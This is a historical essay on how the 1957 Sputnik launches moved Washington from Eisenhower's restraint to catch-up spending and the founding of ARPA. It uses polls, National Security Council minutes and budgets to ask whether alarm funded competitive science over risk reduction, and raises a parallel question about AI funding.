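# What the Sputnik shock paid for, and whether alarm about AI will do the same

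## What Sputnik was and what Washington already knew

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Within a year the United States had founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), and Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans, fellowships, equipment and language study. People now speak of a "Sputnik moment" when a rival's visible technical success seems to call for a national effort to catch up, and since 2016 they have applied the term to several events in artificial intelligence (AI).

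Commentators often cite the surge of money and talent after Sputnik as the clearest case of public alarm driving a country to get ahead of its rival rather than to make nuclear war less likely. If they are right, alarm about AI may also bring in money for faster AI before it brings in money for safer AI. But they may be wrong or only partly right, since the same years brought work on nuclear arms control. To judge their claim, we first need to know what the Soviets launched and whom the launch surprised.

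### The rocket and the two satellites

Sputnik grew out of a scientific programme that Americans had started. In the spring of 1950 James Van Allen and other scientists met in Maryland to discuss an international study of the upper atmosphere. Western European scientists took up the idea, and it became the International Geophysical Year (IGY), a research programme in nearly 70 countries that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, a period of intense solar activity. At a meeting in Rome on 4 October 1954 its organisers approved an American-sponsored plan to orbit satellites during the IGY. The historian Asif Siddiqi recounts in *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year* that the Soviet delegates looked on in silence. On 29 July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch satellites. Four days later Leonid Sedov, a specialist in gas dynamics, called journalists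 to the Soviet embassy in Copenhagen and told them that a launch would be possible within two years.

The exchange helped Sergey Korolev, the chief designer of Soviet long-range missiles, who had tried since the late 1940s to interest his government in satellites. In May 1954 the government had ordered him to build the R-7, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) able to carry a nuclear warhead. A senior artillery officer told him that the R-7 must finish its flight tests before anyone considered a satellite. The American announcement gave Korolev an argument for a satellite and a date to beat. On 30 August 1955 he won the use of an R-7 for a modest satellite programme, and he proposed to launch just before the IGY opened, which would guarantee that the Soviet satellite was first.

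Korolev's original design, Object D, was a laboratory of 1,000 to 1,400 kilograms, with 200 to 300 kilograms of scientific instruments. (Objects A, B, V and G were containers for nuclear warheads.) By the end of 1956, suppliers were late and the engines were weaker than planned. Korolev also wrongly believed that the Americans had tried and failed to orbit a satellite that September, which added to his hurry. He postponed the laboratory and asked permission to fly a small, much simpler satellite with a radio transmitter.

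The first three R-7 launches, between May and July 1957, all failed. On 21 August the fourth rocket flew 6,500 kilometres from Tyura-Tam in Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka peninsula, and six days later the Soviet news agency TASS announced a missile that could reach "any region of the terrestrial globe". The American press gave the claim little attention. Another R-7 repeated the flight on 7 September, and on 4 October an R-7 carried a satellite in place of a warhead.

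Sputnik 1 was an aluminium-alloy sphere 58 centimetres across. It weighed 83.6 kilograms, including 51 kilograms for the power supply. Two radio transmitters produced the famous beeps, and most of the remaining equipment regulated and measured the temperature and pressure inside. It circled the Earth every 96 minutes at heights between 228 and 947 kilometres. Sputnik 2 followed on 3 November with a 508-kilogram payload that included a dog named Laika, according to NASA's history of its own origins.

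The American counterpart, Project Vanguard, was still months from orbit. In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's own journal, Ryan and Keeley (2017) trace this to a choice President Eisenhower's administration made in the autumn of 1955. It picked Vanguard, a Naval Research Laboratory design, over an Army proposal that used the existing Redstone rocket. Two of Vanguard's stages were still under development, so it could not fly before 1958, a year later than the Army's satellite. But Vanguard promised better instruments, and because it was unclassified and separate from the missile programmes, it would not expose military technology or delay the missiles.

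### Why the rocket mattered more than the satellite

A satellite stays up because it moves sideways so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. Close to the Earth, this takes about 8,000 metres per second, the speed TASS gave for Sputnik. A warhead can reach another continent at a somewhat lower speed because it doesn't have to stay up. A rocket that can put a given weight into orbit can therefore carry at least that weight across an ocean. American officials had made this connection two years before Sputnik. *NSC 5520* (1955), the National Security Council paper that set American satellite policy, predicted in its technical annex that a satellite would come close to the speed and altitude of an ICBM.

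The weight of the Soviet satellites was significant because the drafters thought the United States could orbit only 5 to 10 pounds with adapted rocket parts. The Soviets launched a 184-pound satellite in October and a 1,118-pound one in November.

This was limited evidence of a Soviet missile threat. A warhead has to survive the heat of re-entry and come down near its target, and Sputnik had to do neither. Launching one rocket from a test range also did not mean having a force of missiles ready to fire. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on a meeting of 12 September 1957, Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, told the National Security Council that his analysts could not say for certain that the Soviets had tested an ICBM. They were re-examining an estimate that the Soviet Union could have operational ICBMs in 1960 or 1961, though many Americans later took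 Sputnik as confirmation that it already had them.

Sputnik 1 was not a weapon. NSC 5520 had already pointed out that a bomb could not be dropped from a satellite, because anything released from a satellite keeps the satellite's speed and stays beside it in orbit. It allowed that a large satellite might conceivably fire a guided missile at the ground, but said that a satellite would always be a poor choice for the purpose. Sputnik 1 could not spy either, since the equipment that Siddiqi lists includes no camera. Newspapers nevertheless carried a claim that it was photographing the United States, and Eisenhower asked about the claim on 10 October, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1957). Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, thought the rumour groundless but admitted that he could not be certain.

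### What officials had foreseen

American officials had expected a Soviet satellite, and several had expected the stir it would cause. The earliest forecast came from Jimmy Lipp, who had contributed to RAND's *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946), a mainly technical feasibility study that General Curtis LeMay of the air staff ordered with a three-week deadline. Nine months after the study, Lipp wrote in another paper that the world would regard the first nation to achieve something significant in space as the leader in both military and scientific technique. He asked readers to imagine the "consternation and admiration" in the United States if another nation turned out to have a satellite already.

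NSC 5520, a National Security Council paper dated 20 May 1955, proposed launching a small scientific satellite by 1958 at a cost of about $20 million. It predicted that considerable prestige would go to whichever nation launched first, and warned that a Soviet first, with its unmistakable link to missile technology, might weaken the will of other countries to resist communist threats. In a memorandum that went to the Council with the paper, Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to Eisenhower, wrote that the prestige at stake made this "a race that we cannot afford to lose". He also wrote that Soviet propaganda could use an American satellite to stir up "potentially boundless fears" without good reason.

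The policy was also meant to test the principle of "Freedom of Space" with a scientific satellite. An aircraft that crosses a border without permission violates the airspace of the country below, but in 1955 nobody had settled whether a satellite did too. The drafters ruled out any step that implied a duty to ask the countries below for consent. Ryan and Keeley explain that a peaceful satellite would prepare the way for reconnaissance satellites. Historians still argue over how much this motive influenced the decision to build, but Quarles had it in mind on 10 October. He told the Council that Sputnik had passed over practically every nation on earth and no government had protested, so the Soviets had been "very helpful" in this respect.

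Meanwhile, the CIA was warning of a Soviet satellite. In September 1954 Richard Bissell, a senior official there, judged the United States and the Soviet Union about equally able to orbit a simple satellite and urged that the United States do it first. An intelligence estimate in December 1955 projected that the Soviets could do it by 1958. Another, in March 1957, projected that they could do it that year and would probably make a major effort to be first. Nobody at the agency could predict the launch date. Ryan and Keeley, who defend the agency, distinguish strategic warning that an event is likely, or that a rival is capable of it, from tactical warning of when it will happen. A 1958 CIA review was more critical. The reviewers wrote that the analysts had been right that the Soviets could orbit a satellite in 1957 but had never predicted that they would.

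Ryan and Keeley wrote for the CIA's journal, so their verdict that there was no intelligence failure deserves some caution. Dulles also had reason to defend the agency when he told the Council that the launch "had not come as a surprise". But the policy papers of 1955 support them on the main point, and their drafters had no failure to excuse. Washington did learn in October, as Quarles conceded, that Soviet long-range rocketry was more advanced than it had believed.

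Eisenhower had heard the argument about prestige and given it little weight. When Vanguard's rising cost came before the Council in May 1956, he remarked that he had never been notably enthusiastic about the project but could not back out of it. He had not been trying to beat the Soviet Union to the first satellite. His government learned something from Sputnik about Soviet rockets, but the larger change was in salience, meaning how prominent an issue is to the public, the press and decision-makers. The spending that followed is therefore useful evidence of what salience leads a government to fund.

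### Four dangers and a sorting test

A government that wanted to make nuclear catastrophe less likely in 1957 had at least four dangers to work on. One was a surprise attack that would destroy a country's bombers and missiles before they could leave the ground. Fear of such an attack is dangerous in itself because it gives a country a reason to strike first. The U.S. government already took the problem seriously. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1955–1957, Volume XIX* covers scientific and technological work to reduce the country's vulnerability to surprise attack. War could also begin by accident, through a false alarm or a mistaken order, and an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, which leaves little time to find the mistake.

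The other two dangers did not depend on a war. One was radioactive fallout, which bomb tests in the atmosphere scattered over people far from the test site. Dulles mentioned in his October briefing that the Soviets had recently tested a large hydrogen bomb at Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic. The other was that nuclear weapons could spread to more countries. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain already had them, and each additional government that acquired them might use them or lose control of them.

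Work on any of these dangers is risk reduction, which aims to make a catastrophe less likely or less harmful, whoever is ahead. Competitive science is research, training and engineering that a country funds mainly to match or pass a rival. An effort was competitive if it would not have been worth funding had the rival been behind. Work that would still have been worth funding is not necessarily risk reduction, because plenty of worthwhile research has no bearing on catastrophe. For example, Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, suggested at the October meeting that the government could make more of American achievements in cancer research. That research was worth funding wherever the Soviets stood, but it would not have prevented a war.

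The question is about the rival's position, not its existence. A Soviet Union with fewer missiles could still have destroyed American cities, so a radar that warns of an attack is useful even when the rival is behind. An advantage of the test is that it doesn't rely on what sponsors say about their projects, because in a frightened country they can present almost anything as an answer to the enemy. Its weakness is that it requires a judgement about a world that never existed, so people who agree on the facts may still answer it differently.

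At the same October meeting, Arthur Larson, the director of the US Information Agency, asked whether the country should plan to make some of the next great breakthroughs first, such as a manned satellite or a journey to the Moon. His reason, according to the National Security Council minutes, was the damage that would build up if the United States kept losing. The proposal was clearly competitive, since there would have been no losses to make up for if the Soviets had been behind. Bronk had warned a few minutes earlier against drawing the whole scientific community into a race to do everything before the Russians. Sputnik 1 was clearly competitive too, since Korolev postponed a laboratory full of instruments in order to be first.

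Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal of July 1955 counts as risk reduction. He proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other conduct reconnaissance flights over their territory, which would have made it harder for either to prepare an attack unseen. The agreement would still have been valuable if the Soviet Union were behind, because a weaker Soviet Union would have had more reason to fear an American first strike and perhaps been more tempted to act before one came. The United States would probably have learned more from the flights, because Soviet territory was much harder to visit, but that advantage also did not depend on who led in rockets.

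The satellite that NSC 5520 proposed offered both prestige and a precedent for overflight. The United States lost the prestige of launching first when the Soviets launched Sputnik on 4 October. The precedent was useful whoever set it, and the Soviets set it at no cost to the United States. But it is hard to classify as defensive or offensive, because the right to look down on another country is as useful for finding targets as for warning of an attack.

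## October 1957 to January 1958: how the launch became a contest to be won

Quarles had already made his point about overflight to Eisenhower in private at the White House on 8 October, two days before the Council met. He said that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by establishing free passage in space. Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite, according to NASA's history of its origins. The minutes stayed secret until 1976, according to the National Council for the Social Studies, so the public did not hear one of the government's better reasons for staying calm.

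Three months later Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told his party that the country was in an "urgent race" to control outer space. Eisenhower never accepted that description, but by then he had agreed to several requests from people who did.

### October: a plan and an exception to it

Eisenhower also asked Quarles on 8 October whether the Army could have launched a satellite first. *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a study of Eisenhower's presidency, reports that Quarles said the Army's Redstone rocket could have done it a year or more earlier. In September 1956 the Army team had flown a Jupiter-C, a rocket developed from the Redstone, to a height of 682 miles and a distance of 3,350 miles, under orders not to put a satellite in its nose. The team's leader, Wernher von Braun, was showing Neil McElroy, the incoming secretary of defense, around the Redstone Arsenal in Alabama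 when news of Sputnik arrived. Von Braun begged McElroy for permission to launch a satellite and said he needed sixty days.

Also on 8 October, before he had answered any questions from the press, Eisenhower asked the outgoing secretary, Charles Wilson, to have the Army prepare a Jupiter-C. According to NASA, the order did not reach the arsenal until 8 November. The request was a small step but a competitive one, since Vanguard would have met the scientific purpose and nobody would have wanted a second launcher in a hurry if the Soviets had been behind.

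When 245 reporters met Eisenhower the next day, the first asked what he was going to do about a Soviet satellite and a Soviet ICBM, "none of which this country has done". Another asked whether American scientists had been wrong not to see that they were in a race. Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, replied that the cost of Vanguard had risen from $22 million to $110 million without anyone asking for a nickel to speed it up. He said that the satellite itself did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". The rest of his answer is quoted less often. He said that the launch proved the Soviets had a very powerful rocket, "and that is important", conceded that they had possibly gained a political advantage around the world, and wished that his own missile programme were further ahead. The reporters brought up the race, but Eisenhower accepted some of their premises.

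At the National Security Council on 10 October, Eisenhower answered Larson's plea to win the next great breakthrough. He said the United States could not set up a vast programme of basic research and then try to outdo the Russians in every part of it. He told everyone present to say that they had a good plan and would stick to it. According to the minutes, Quarles reported that the Soviets had offered to carry American instruments on one of their satellites, and that the United States was looking for a good reason to refuse. Quarles denied that there was a race, but he still judged the offer by which side would gain more from it. He thought the United States would lose more than it gained, because American instruments were better.

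On 15 October Eisenhower met his Science Advisory Committee, which Truman had set up in 1951 but never consulted. *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007) draws on the minutes that General Andrew Goodpaster took. Isidor Rabi, the physicist who chaired the committee, thought the United States still had some advantages but the Soviets could overtake it, just as the United States had overtaken Western Europe in twenty or thirty years. Edwin Land, the president of Polaroid, said the Soviets were teaching their young people to enjoy science, while Americans were mass-producing things they had already invented. He asked whether Eisenhower could inspire the country.

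Eisenhower liked the idea. He hoped to create the kind of enthusiasm for science that he remembered for athletics in his youth, and he thought that people's alarm "could be turned to a collective result". Rabi proposed a presidential science adviser, and James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added that the adviser should have a committee behind him. Killian also said the country needed leadership more than money. Earlier in 1957, Wilson had cut basic research by 10 percent. The scientists had wanted better access to the president for years, and after Sputnik Eisenhower was ready to listen.

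### November: Sputnik 2 and the televised speech

The Soviets launched Sputnik 2 on 3 November. Lifting it required a rocket with at least 500,000 pounds of thrust, enough to send an ICBM 5,000 miles. This launch was harder to dismiss as one small ball in the air, as Eisenhower had dismissed Sputnik 1 in October.

Eisenhower spoke on television on 7 November. He listed the weapons the United States already had, said that satellites had no direct effect on its security, and judged the free world distinctly stronger than the communist countries. Then he warned that the United States "could fall behind" unless it met certain requirements at once. He named Killian as his science adviser, moved the advisory committee into the White House, and put a single director over all missile development to stop the services from fighting over it. He asked for more attention to scientific education. He also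 said that the country could have both a sound defence and a sound economy, politely refusing the huge increase in military spending that his critics wanted.

Eisenhower needed the public to be concerned enough to support science and calm enough to accept his budget, and the speech helped little. In a second speech, in Oklahoma City on 13 November, he was blunter about American strength, saying it would be some time before either side's long-range missiles matched even a small fraction of the destructive power of American bombers. Gallup measured his popularity at 57 percent that month, down from 79 percent in January. Sputnik was only one cause. The economy was also weak, and many people were angry that he had used troops to integrate a high school in Little Rock, Arkansas. On 25 November he had a mild stroke and could not give the third speech he had planned.

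### December and January: hearings and rockets

Johnson opened his hearings on the day of the stroke. His aide George Reedy told Logsdon, in *George Reedy Interview (1992)*, that he had let the subject rest for about two weeks after the launch. Then Charles Brewton, a former Senate aide, drove Reedy into the hills outside Austin and argued that space could "clobber the Republicans", bring great advances and make Johnson president. Reedy stayed up most of the night reading and wrote Johnson a long memorandum on 17 October. He remembered Johnson as reluctant at first, but according to NASA, another aide, Glen Wilson, remembered Johnson planning an investigation on the night of the launch. Johnson's staff certainly saw the political opportunity. In *Shooting the Moon*, McDougall quotes an aide's promise that the issue would "blast the Republicans out of the water".

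Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former secretary of the Air Force, had wanted the full Armed Services Committee to investigate, but Johnson used a subcommittee he chaired. Both men were possible candidates for president in 1960. Symington openly blamed Eisenhower, and Johnson wanted to look statesmanlike by comparison, so he sought Republican support and avoided attacking the president directly.

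The hearings were under way when the Navy tried to launch Vanguard on 6 December. John Hagen, who ran the project, had described the December rocket to the Council as a test vehicle, but reporters and camera crews came expecting a satellite launch. The rocket exploded on the launch pad with a payload of about two kilograms. Newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik", and the *New York Times* reported a blow to American prestige. Officials had praised the programme's openness, but it also meant that the failure was public. The Soviet Union had kept the failures of its first three R-7 rockets secret.

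On 7 January 1958 Johnson told Senate Democrats that whoever won the race in space would be "masters of infinity", with total control over the earth. He complained that the administration had made its decisions within the limits of the annual budget. At a White House meeting that month, William Knowland, the Republican leader in the Senate, also wanted a satellite up soon, but to keep demands on the budget from going "hog wild". Eisenhower grumbled, according to the State Department's *Record of Legislative Leadership Meeting*, that the country had fallen behind "in a contest which we never considered a contest". The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* shows that he nevertheless told McElroy and Killian he thought both satellite programmes belonged in the highest-priority group, alongside the main missiles. In 1955 he had approved a satellite on condition that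 it did not interfere with the missiles.

The Army launched Explorer 1 on a Jupiter-C on the night of 31 January. It carried James Van Allen's radiation detector, which the Vanguard team had planned to fly on a later satellite. Eisenhower was relieved and asked his press secretary not to make "too great a hullabaloo" about the launch.

### How alarmed the public was

The polls do not match the many accounts that say Sputnik frightened the whole country. One such account, a history that ARPA commissioned in the 1970s, describes shock and fear as universal. It relies heavily on the memories of insiders such as Herbert York, the agency's first chief scientist, who recalled that everyone was shocked. Donald Michael, a social psychologist and physicist, reviewed the polls at a seminar in October 1958, and his figures appear in the International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions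 to Crisis* (1958).

| Survey | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Survey Research Center, six months before the launch | American public | Half had never heard of an earth satellite |
| Sidney Hollander Associates, before and after the launch | Baltimore | 60% had heard of satellites and about 17% had a realistic idea of what they were, with little change after the launch |
| Gallup, after the launch | Washington and Chicago | 50% saw a blow to American prestige, and 60% expected the United States to make the next great advance |
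| *Minneapolis Star and Tribune*, after the launch | Minnesota | 65% thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days of the Soviet one |
| Opinion Research Corporation, after the launch | Sample not described | 13% thought the country dangerously behind, 36% behind but able to catch up, and 46% at least level |

Michael gave no sample sizes and few exact dates, and a poll in one city or state doesn't represent the nation. But the surveys used different questions in different places, and none found a panicking majority. Only about half the people Gallup asked were surprised. When Gallup asked how the Soviets had done it, 30 percent said that they had worked harder, 20 percent credited captured German scientists, and a quarter had no explanation. A reporter asking about Sputnik in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, usually got a grin and a joke. That October the anthropologist Rhoda Métraux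 asked fifth- and sixth-graders to write about Sputnik or draw it, and several were excited and optimistic, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center.

However, about half the public seems to have seen a Soviet lead. American Heritage cites a Gallup poll in which half of Americans believed that the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets. The Opinion Research Corporation asked a different question and found that 49 percent thought the country was behind, though only 13 percent called the gap dangerous. The journalist Samuel Lubell thought that people in New Jersey were more worried than they let on.

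Opinion may have changed over the autumn as well. In an interview reproduced on the blog dannyboston (2017), the historian Michael Neufeld said that polls at first showed little concern and considerable admiration for the Soviets, and that concern grew after Sputnik 2. Donald Michael dated so few of his polls that they cannot show how much concern grew, but they do rule out the familiar story that the first beeps terrified the nation.

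Alarm was much stronger in the press and in Washington. The *New York Times* gave the launch a three-row headline, though the *Milwaukee Sentinel* put a short article on page three. *Life* magazine published "The Case for Being Panicky", and the *New York Post* wrote that Americans now knew how it felt to be a "have-not nation". Richard Russell, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said there was no doubt that the Russians had "the ultimate weapon". Michael concluded that if there had been any trauma, it was in Washington, where leaders had mistaken the volume of news coverage for the public mood.

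Eisenhower seems to have made this mistake himself. On 7 November he told the Council he had heard that day that "fear had pervaded the population", and he later wrote of a wave of near-hysteria. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues that "elite voices" created the crisis and that most Americans did not panic. The polls support his claim about the public. So the surge followed the attention that politicians, editors and officials gave the launch, and their belief that voters were frightened mattered more than voters' actual fear.

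### What people thought had gone wrong

People were alarmed for different reasons. Symington saw a military danger. According to the Associated Press' *Ike, Scientists Plan Discussions On Missiles, Satellite Progress* (1957), he told reporters on 13 October that the United States must take immediate steps to catch up, though he accepted that the Soviets did not yet have an operational ICBM. He blamed Eisenhower's cost-cutting and wanted an investigation and a faster missile programme. The armed services also wanted more weapons, as did a secret panel on civil defence, whose Gaither report reached Eisenhower in November.

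Larson was more worried about prestige, and so was Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, who described the first foreign reactions as "pretty somber". They had better evidence of lost prestige abroad than Symington had of an operational missile force. The United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) concluded within two weeks of the launch that American prestige had suffered a severe blow and that allies feared a shift in the military balance. Gallup later found American prestige lower in six of seven foreign cities, according to The Globalist. If the problem was lost prestige, the United States could remedy it with a visible success in space.

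Other people, including Land in his complaint to Eisenhower, blamed American schools and comfort. Styles Bridges, a Republican senator, advised the country to worry less about the height of the tailfins on its cars. These critics wanted better science teaching and harder work. Officials had begun to plan federal help for science and mathematics teaching before the launch, and Sputnik made it easier to win support for the plan.

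Quarles, Bronk and Sherman Adams, Eisenhower's chief of staff, saw no emergency and wanted the government to continue with the programmes it had. Adams mocked the idea of keeping score in a celestial basketball game. In testimony that November, Quarles said he found "no cause for national alarm" in the satellites, and he warned Congress against hitting the Moon with a rocket just to be first.

Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, came closest to describing a danger that the two countries shared. He told the Council that diplomats at the United Nations were beginning to see that the launch had not changed the fundamentals, because each side could still annihilate the other. But he said this to reassure his colleagues that no country would quickly switch sides, and he proposed nothing to make annihilation less likely.

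### Eisenhower's case for restraint

Eisenhower's position was stronger than most of his critics could know. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and their pictures led him to believe that the Soviets were still testing ICBMs and had made no preparations to deploy them. Allen Dulles urged him to tell the public about the flights. He refused, to keep the programme secret, and wrote to a friend that some of what he could not mention would do much to calm people.

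He also had a technical reason to wait. The first American long-range missiles used liquid fuel that crews had to load just before launch. The Air Force and the Navy were developing solid-fuel missiles that could stand ready for use, so rushing to build many of the early models would have produced weapons that were about to become obsolete. He had not neglected missiles. Government spending on them rose from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, and von Braun traced the American delay to the years from 1945 to 1951.

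Eisenhower told congressional leaders in January that a country could do almost anything for one year, but that it might have to keep up this effort for thirty or forty. If defence outgrew what the economy could support, the government would have to impose controls, and he wrote to the financier Frank Altschul that a "garrison state" could destroy the way of life it was meant to defend. According to ARPA's history, he also thought that sabre-rattling encouraged the arms race. Restraint could therefore be defended as a way to reduce risk as well as save money. It would have been worthwhile if the Soviets were behind, because that was when an American build-up might have frightened them most.

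Eisenhower was asking Americans to trust evidence they could not see, from a government that had just admitted underestimating Soviet rockets. He had also underestimated how much prestige mattered. The historian Robert Divine thinks that Eisenhower was right to refuse extreme measures but failed to convince Americans that they were safe. That seems fair, although the secrecy of the U-2 left him with little evidence he could show them.

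Eisenhower's largest concession was to accept a defence budget increase of about $2 billion, which he thought unnecessary, though the Gaither panel had wanted $3 billion to $5 billion more every year. He also accepted a larger federal role in education than he liked. He appointed Killian willingly, having told the scientists that he had often felt the need for such help.

### Why the demand to catch up prevailed

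Symington, Larson and Land wanted different things, but each thought that the Soviets were ahead in something and that the United States had to close the gap. Because they could all ask for what they wanted in those terms, they could support one another without agreeing on whether the gap was in missiles, reputation or schools. Eisenhower and Quarles had to persuade people that there was no emergency in any of the three.

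The advocates of catching up also had proposals ready. Von Braun had a rocket he could launch once he got permission, the services had six long-range missiles in development, and scientists had long asked for a place in the White House. The evidence for this explanation is good, because the proposals date from before the launch, but the explanation is incomplete, because advocates of arms control had proposals too. Eisenhower had offered Open Skies in 1955, diplomats had discussed disarmament in London during 1957, and Rigden writes that a treaty to end nuclear tests had become one of the president's major goals by then. The Army could launch a Jupiter-C without Soviet consent, but an inspection agreement or a test ban required it, and so could not give a worried Congress a result by January.

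The services lobbied hard. General James Gavin, who ran the Army's research, had asked for $519 million for missiles and received $374 million, and his resignation that winter made Johnson's hearings more heated. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, York told Eisenhower at a later meeting that the Army and the Air Force were talking about unapproved satellite projects. The evidence against industry is weaker than the Army's own budget requests. *Aviation Week*, a trade magazine, ran scathing editorials about a "technological race", and Mieczkowski thinks, plausibly, that defence companies and scientists both saw a chance to win contracts and grants.

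The election strengthened the demand for action and gave Johnson a reason to take it up, but it did not create that demand. Brewton and Reedy made their electoral motive clear, and the historian Julian Zelizer describes how the politics of national security damaged the Republicans and helped the Democrats in Congress. But reporters were already asking Eisenhower about a race on 9 October, eight days before Reedy wrote his memorandum, and Republicans such as Bridges and Knowland also wanted action.

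It also helped that people could see a lead more easily than a reduction in danger. The evidence for this is indirect, since nobody at the time gave it as a reason. Anyone could compare a Soviet satellite of 1,118 pounds with an American one that burned on the beach, but the public had no similar figure to show that a surprise attack had become less likely. Two months after the launch, only about 4 percent of Americans had seen either Sputnik, so most people knew of the Soviet lead from newspapers and broadcasts, which reported it every day. The photographs that made Eisenhower doubt the danger was urgent were secret.

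## ARPA and NASA, 1958 to 1972

Neil McElroy became secretary of defense five days after the launch of Sputnik, and the armed services were soon competing for control of space. At a meeting on 5 November 1957 the Air Force and the Army each asked for the whole space mission. Army officers called the Moon "the high ground" and wanted orders to take it. The Navy had no chance of getting everything, so it proposed a joint organisation. The Atomic Energy Commission, which hoped to build nuclear-powered rockets, was lobbying to take the mission away from the Defense Department.

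McElroy decided to give space to none of them. Charles Thomas, president of the chemical company Monsanto, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence had urged him to create a strong research agency that answered directly to him. He liked the idea, perhaps because he had set up a small research group of that kind at Procter & Gamble. On 20 November he told a House subcommittee that he planned a "Special Projects Agency" for satellites, space research and probably missile defence. He said it would also be responsible for the "vast weapon systems of the future". Within days he had renamed it the Advanced Research Projects Agency.

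### Why the services fought ARPA

McElroy sent the services a draft charter for ARPA on 21 November, and they objected within two days. They wanted to confine the agency to satellites and missile defence, make it place its contracts through them, and strike out the words "manage" and "operate". Each service expected that developing a new weapon would give it the best claim to use that weapon, so an outside developer threatened its future. Eisenhower was also holding down the defence budget, and the services feared that any money for ARPA would come out of theirs. James Douglas, the secretary of the Air Force, also argued that the future users of a weapon should control its development from the start, and that Congress had given only the services the power to run military research.

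The Joint Chiefs of Staff formally dissented on 6 December. While McElroy was in Europe that month, the Air Force set up its own directorate for satellites and missile defence. He made the Air Force withdraw it. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told a Senate subcommittee that ARPA would be "a very great mistake".

The opposition probably helped McElroy. Eisenhower had been angry for years that the Army and the Air Force were building almost identical medium-range missiles, and Admiral John Clark, ARPA's first deputy director, later said that the services' hostility was one reason the president wanted the agency. So ARPA was partly a response to rivalry between the American services. Tighter control of military research would have been useful regardless of Soviet progress, and the US Chamber of Commerce had asked for it in May 1957, before Sputnik.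 But McElroy also promised Congress that the agency would speed up new weapons, and the Soviet lead created the urgency about satellites.

Defense Secretary Neil McElroy issued Defense Department Directive 5105.15 on 7 February 1958, the date DARPA's *ARPA is born* gives for the agency's founding. The directive allowed ARPA to direct whatever research projects the secretary assigned to it, to have other government agencies do the work, and to sign contracts with companies and universities. ARPA could also build laboratories, subject to existing law, though it never ran any. Carl Vinson, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, doubted that McElroy could create such an agency on his own authority. Congress settled the matter five days after the directive with a law that let the secretary pursue "advanced projects" but did not mention ARPA. The same law let him run space projects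 that the president chose, but only for one year, because Congress had not decided who should control the space program.

### Half a billion dollars in a month

Roy Johnson, a vice-president of General Electric, gave up a salary of $158,000 for one of $18,000 to become ARPA's first director. He knew how to run a large organisation but had no technical background, which troubled Killian and the other White House scientists. On 7 February he was the agency's only professional employee. Clark and York, the chief scientist, joined in late March.

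Government pay was too low to attract leading engineers, so ARPA found them through the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that hired them at higher salaries and lent them to the agency for a year or two. By the middle of 1958 the institute had supplied about 25 scientists and engineers, most of them from companies such as Lockheed, Raytheon and General Electric. They planned the projects, estimated the costs and had the most influence over the choice of contractors, so people on leave from the defence industry helped decide which defence companies got the money. Johnson tried to reduce their influence in December 1958 by creating a technical division of government employees. The agency had about 70 professional staff at its headquarters by June 1959 and rarely went far above that number.

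Congress provided $10 million for ARPA's first months, and the secretary's emergency fund supplied about $40 million more. Johnson, Clark and York had worked together for barely a month when they had to present a budget for the fiscal year that began in July 1958. They chose roughly $500 million, with little to base it on. Congress approved the full request of $520 million, the largest budget of ARPA's first seventeen years.

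| Programme, fiscal year 1959 | Request ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Defence against ICBMs | 157.4 |
| Military reconnaissance satellites | 152.0 |
| Other military space technology, including manned flight and solid propellants | 138.2 |
| Scientific satellites | 72.0 |
| Administration | 0.4 |
| Total | 520.0 |

Some of these projects had begun in the armed services, so the total was not all new money. Even so, Congress had agreed to pay for a programme whose managers had only started to plan it. In the spring of 1958 ARPA had more money than worked-out ideas, and companies rushed to offer their own. Its missile-defence staff sometimes heard seven or eight industry presentations a day. Three parts of Raytheon submitted proposals for the same kind of radar without knowing about one another.

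### Which assignments came first

Accounts of ARPA's original purpose differ. Van Atta, in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery*, names its first three areas as space, missile defence and detecting nuclear tests, while DARPA lists space, missile defence and solid propellants.

The dates support DARPA's account. Eisenhower gave satellites and missile defence the highest priority at a National Security Council meeting on 22 January 1958, two weeks before McElroy founded the agency to work on them. Quarles added solid propellants on 7 June, after a panel of Killian's advisers found that no company had more than nine chemists with doctorates working on them. York assigned materials science in June 1959. ARPA received research on detecting nuclear tests, later known as Vela, only towards the end of Johnson's time as director, which finished in November 1959. Officials later called space, missile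 defence and test detection "presidential issues". Van Atta uses the same label, so he seems to have listed the areas that mattered most to presidents instead of the earliest ones.

Detecting nuclear tests was the clearest example of risk reduction among these assignments, since governments could not agree to stop testing unless they could catch violators. ARPA received this assignment well over a year after space and missile defence. By contrast, the propellant programme aimed to get 10 to 20 percent more thrust from each pound of solid fuel for future missiles and rockets. ARPA placed more than 50 contracts worth about $15 million in its first year.

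The materials programme is harder to classify. Killian's advisers wanted stronger and more heat-resistant materials for missiles and spacecraft, but they thought the real shortage was of trained people. ARPA therefore paid for university laboratories where physicists, chemists and engineers could work together and train more doctoral students. Scientists had proposed such laboratories before Sputnik but had not got the money.

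### A civilian agency for space

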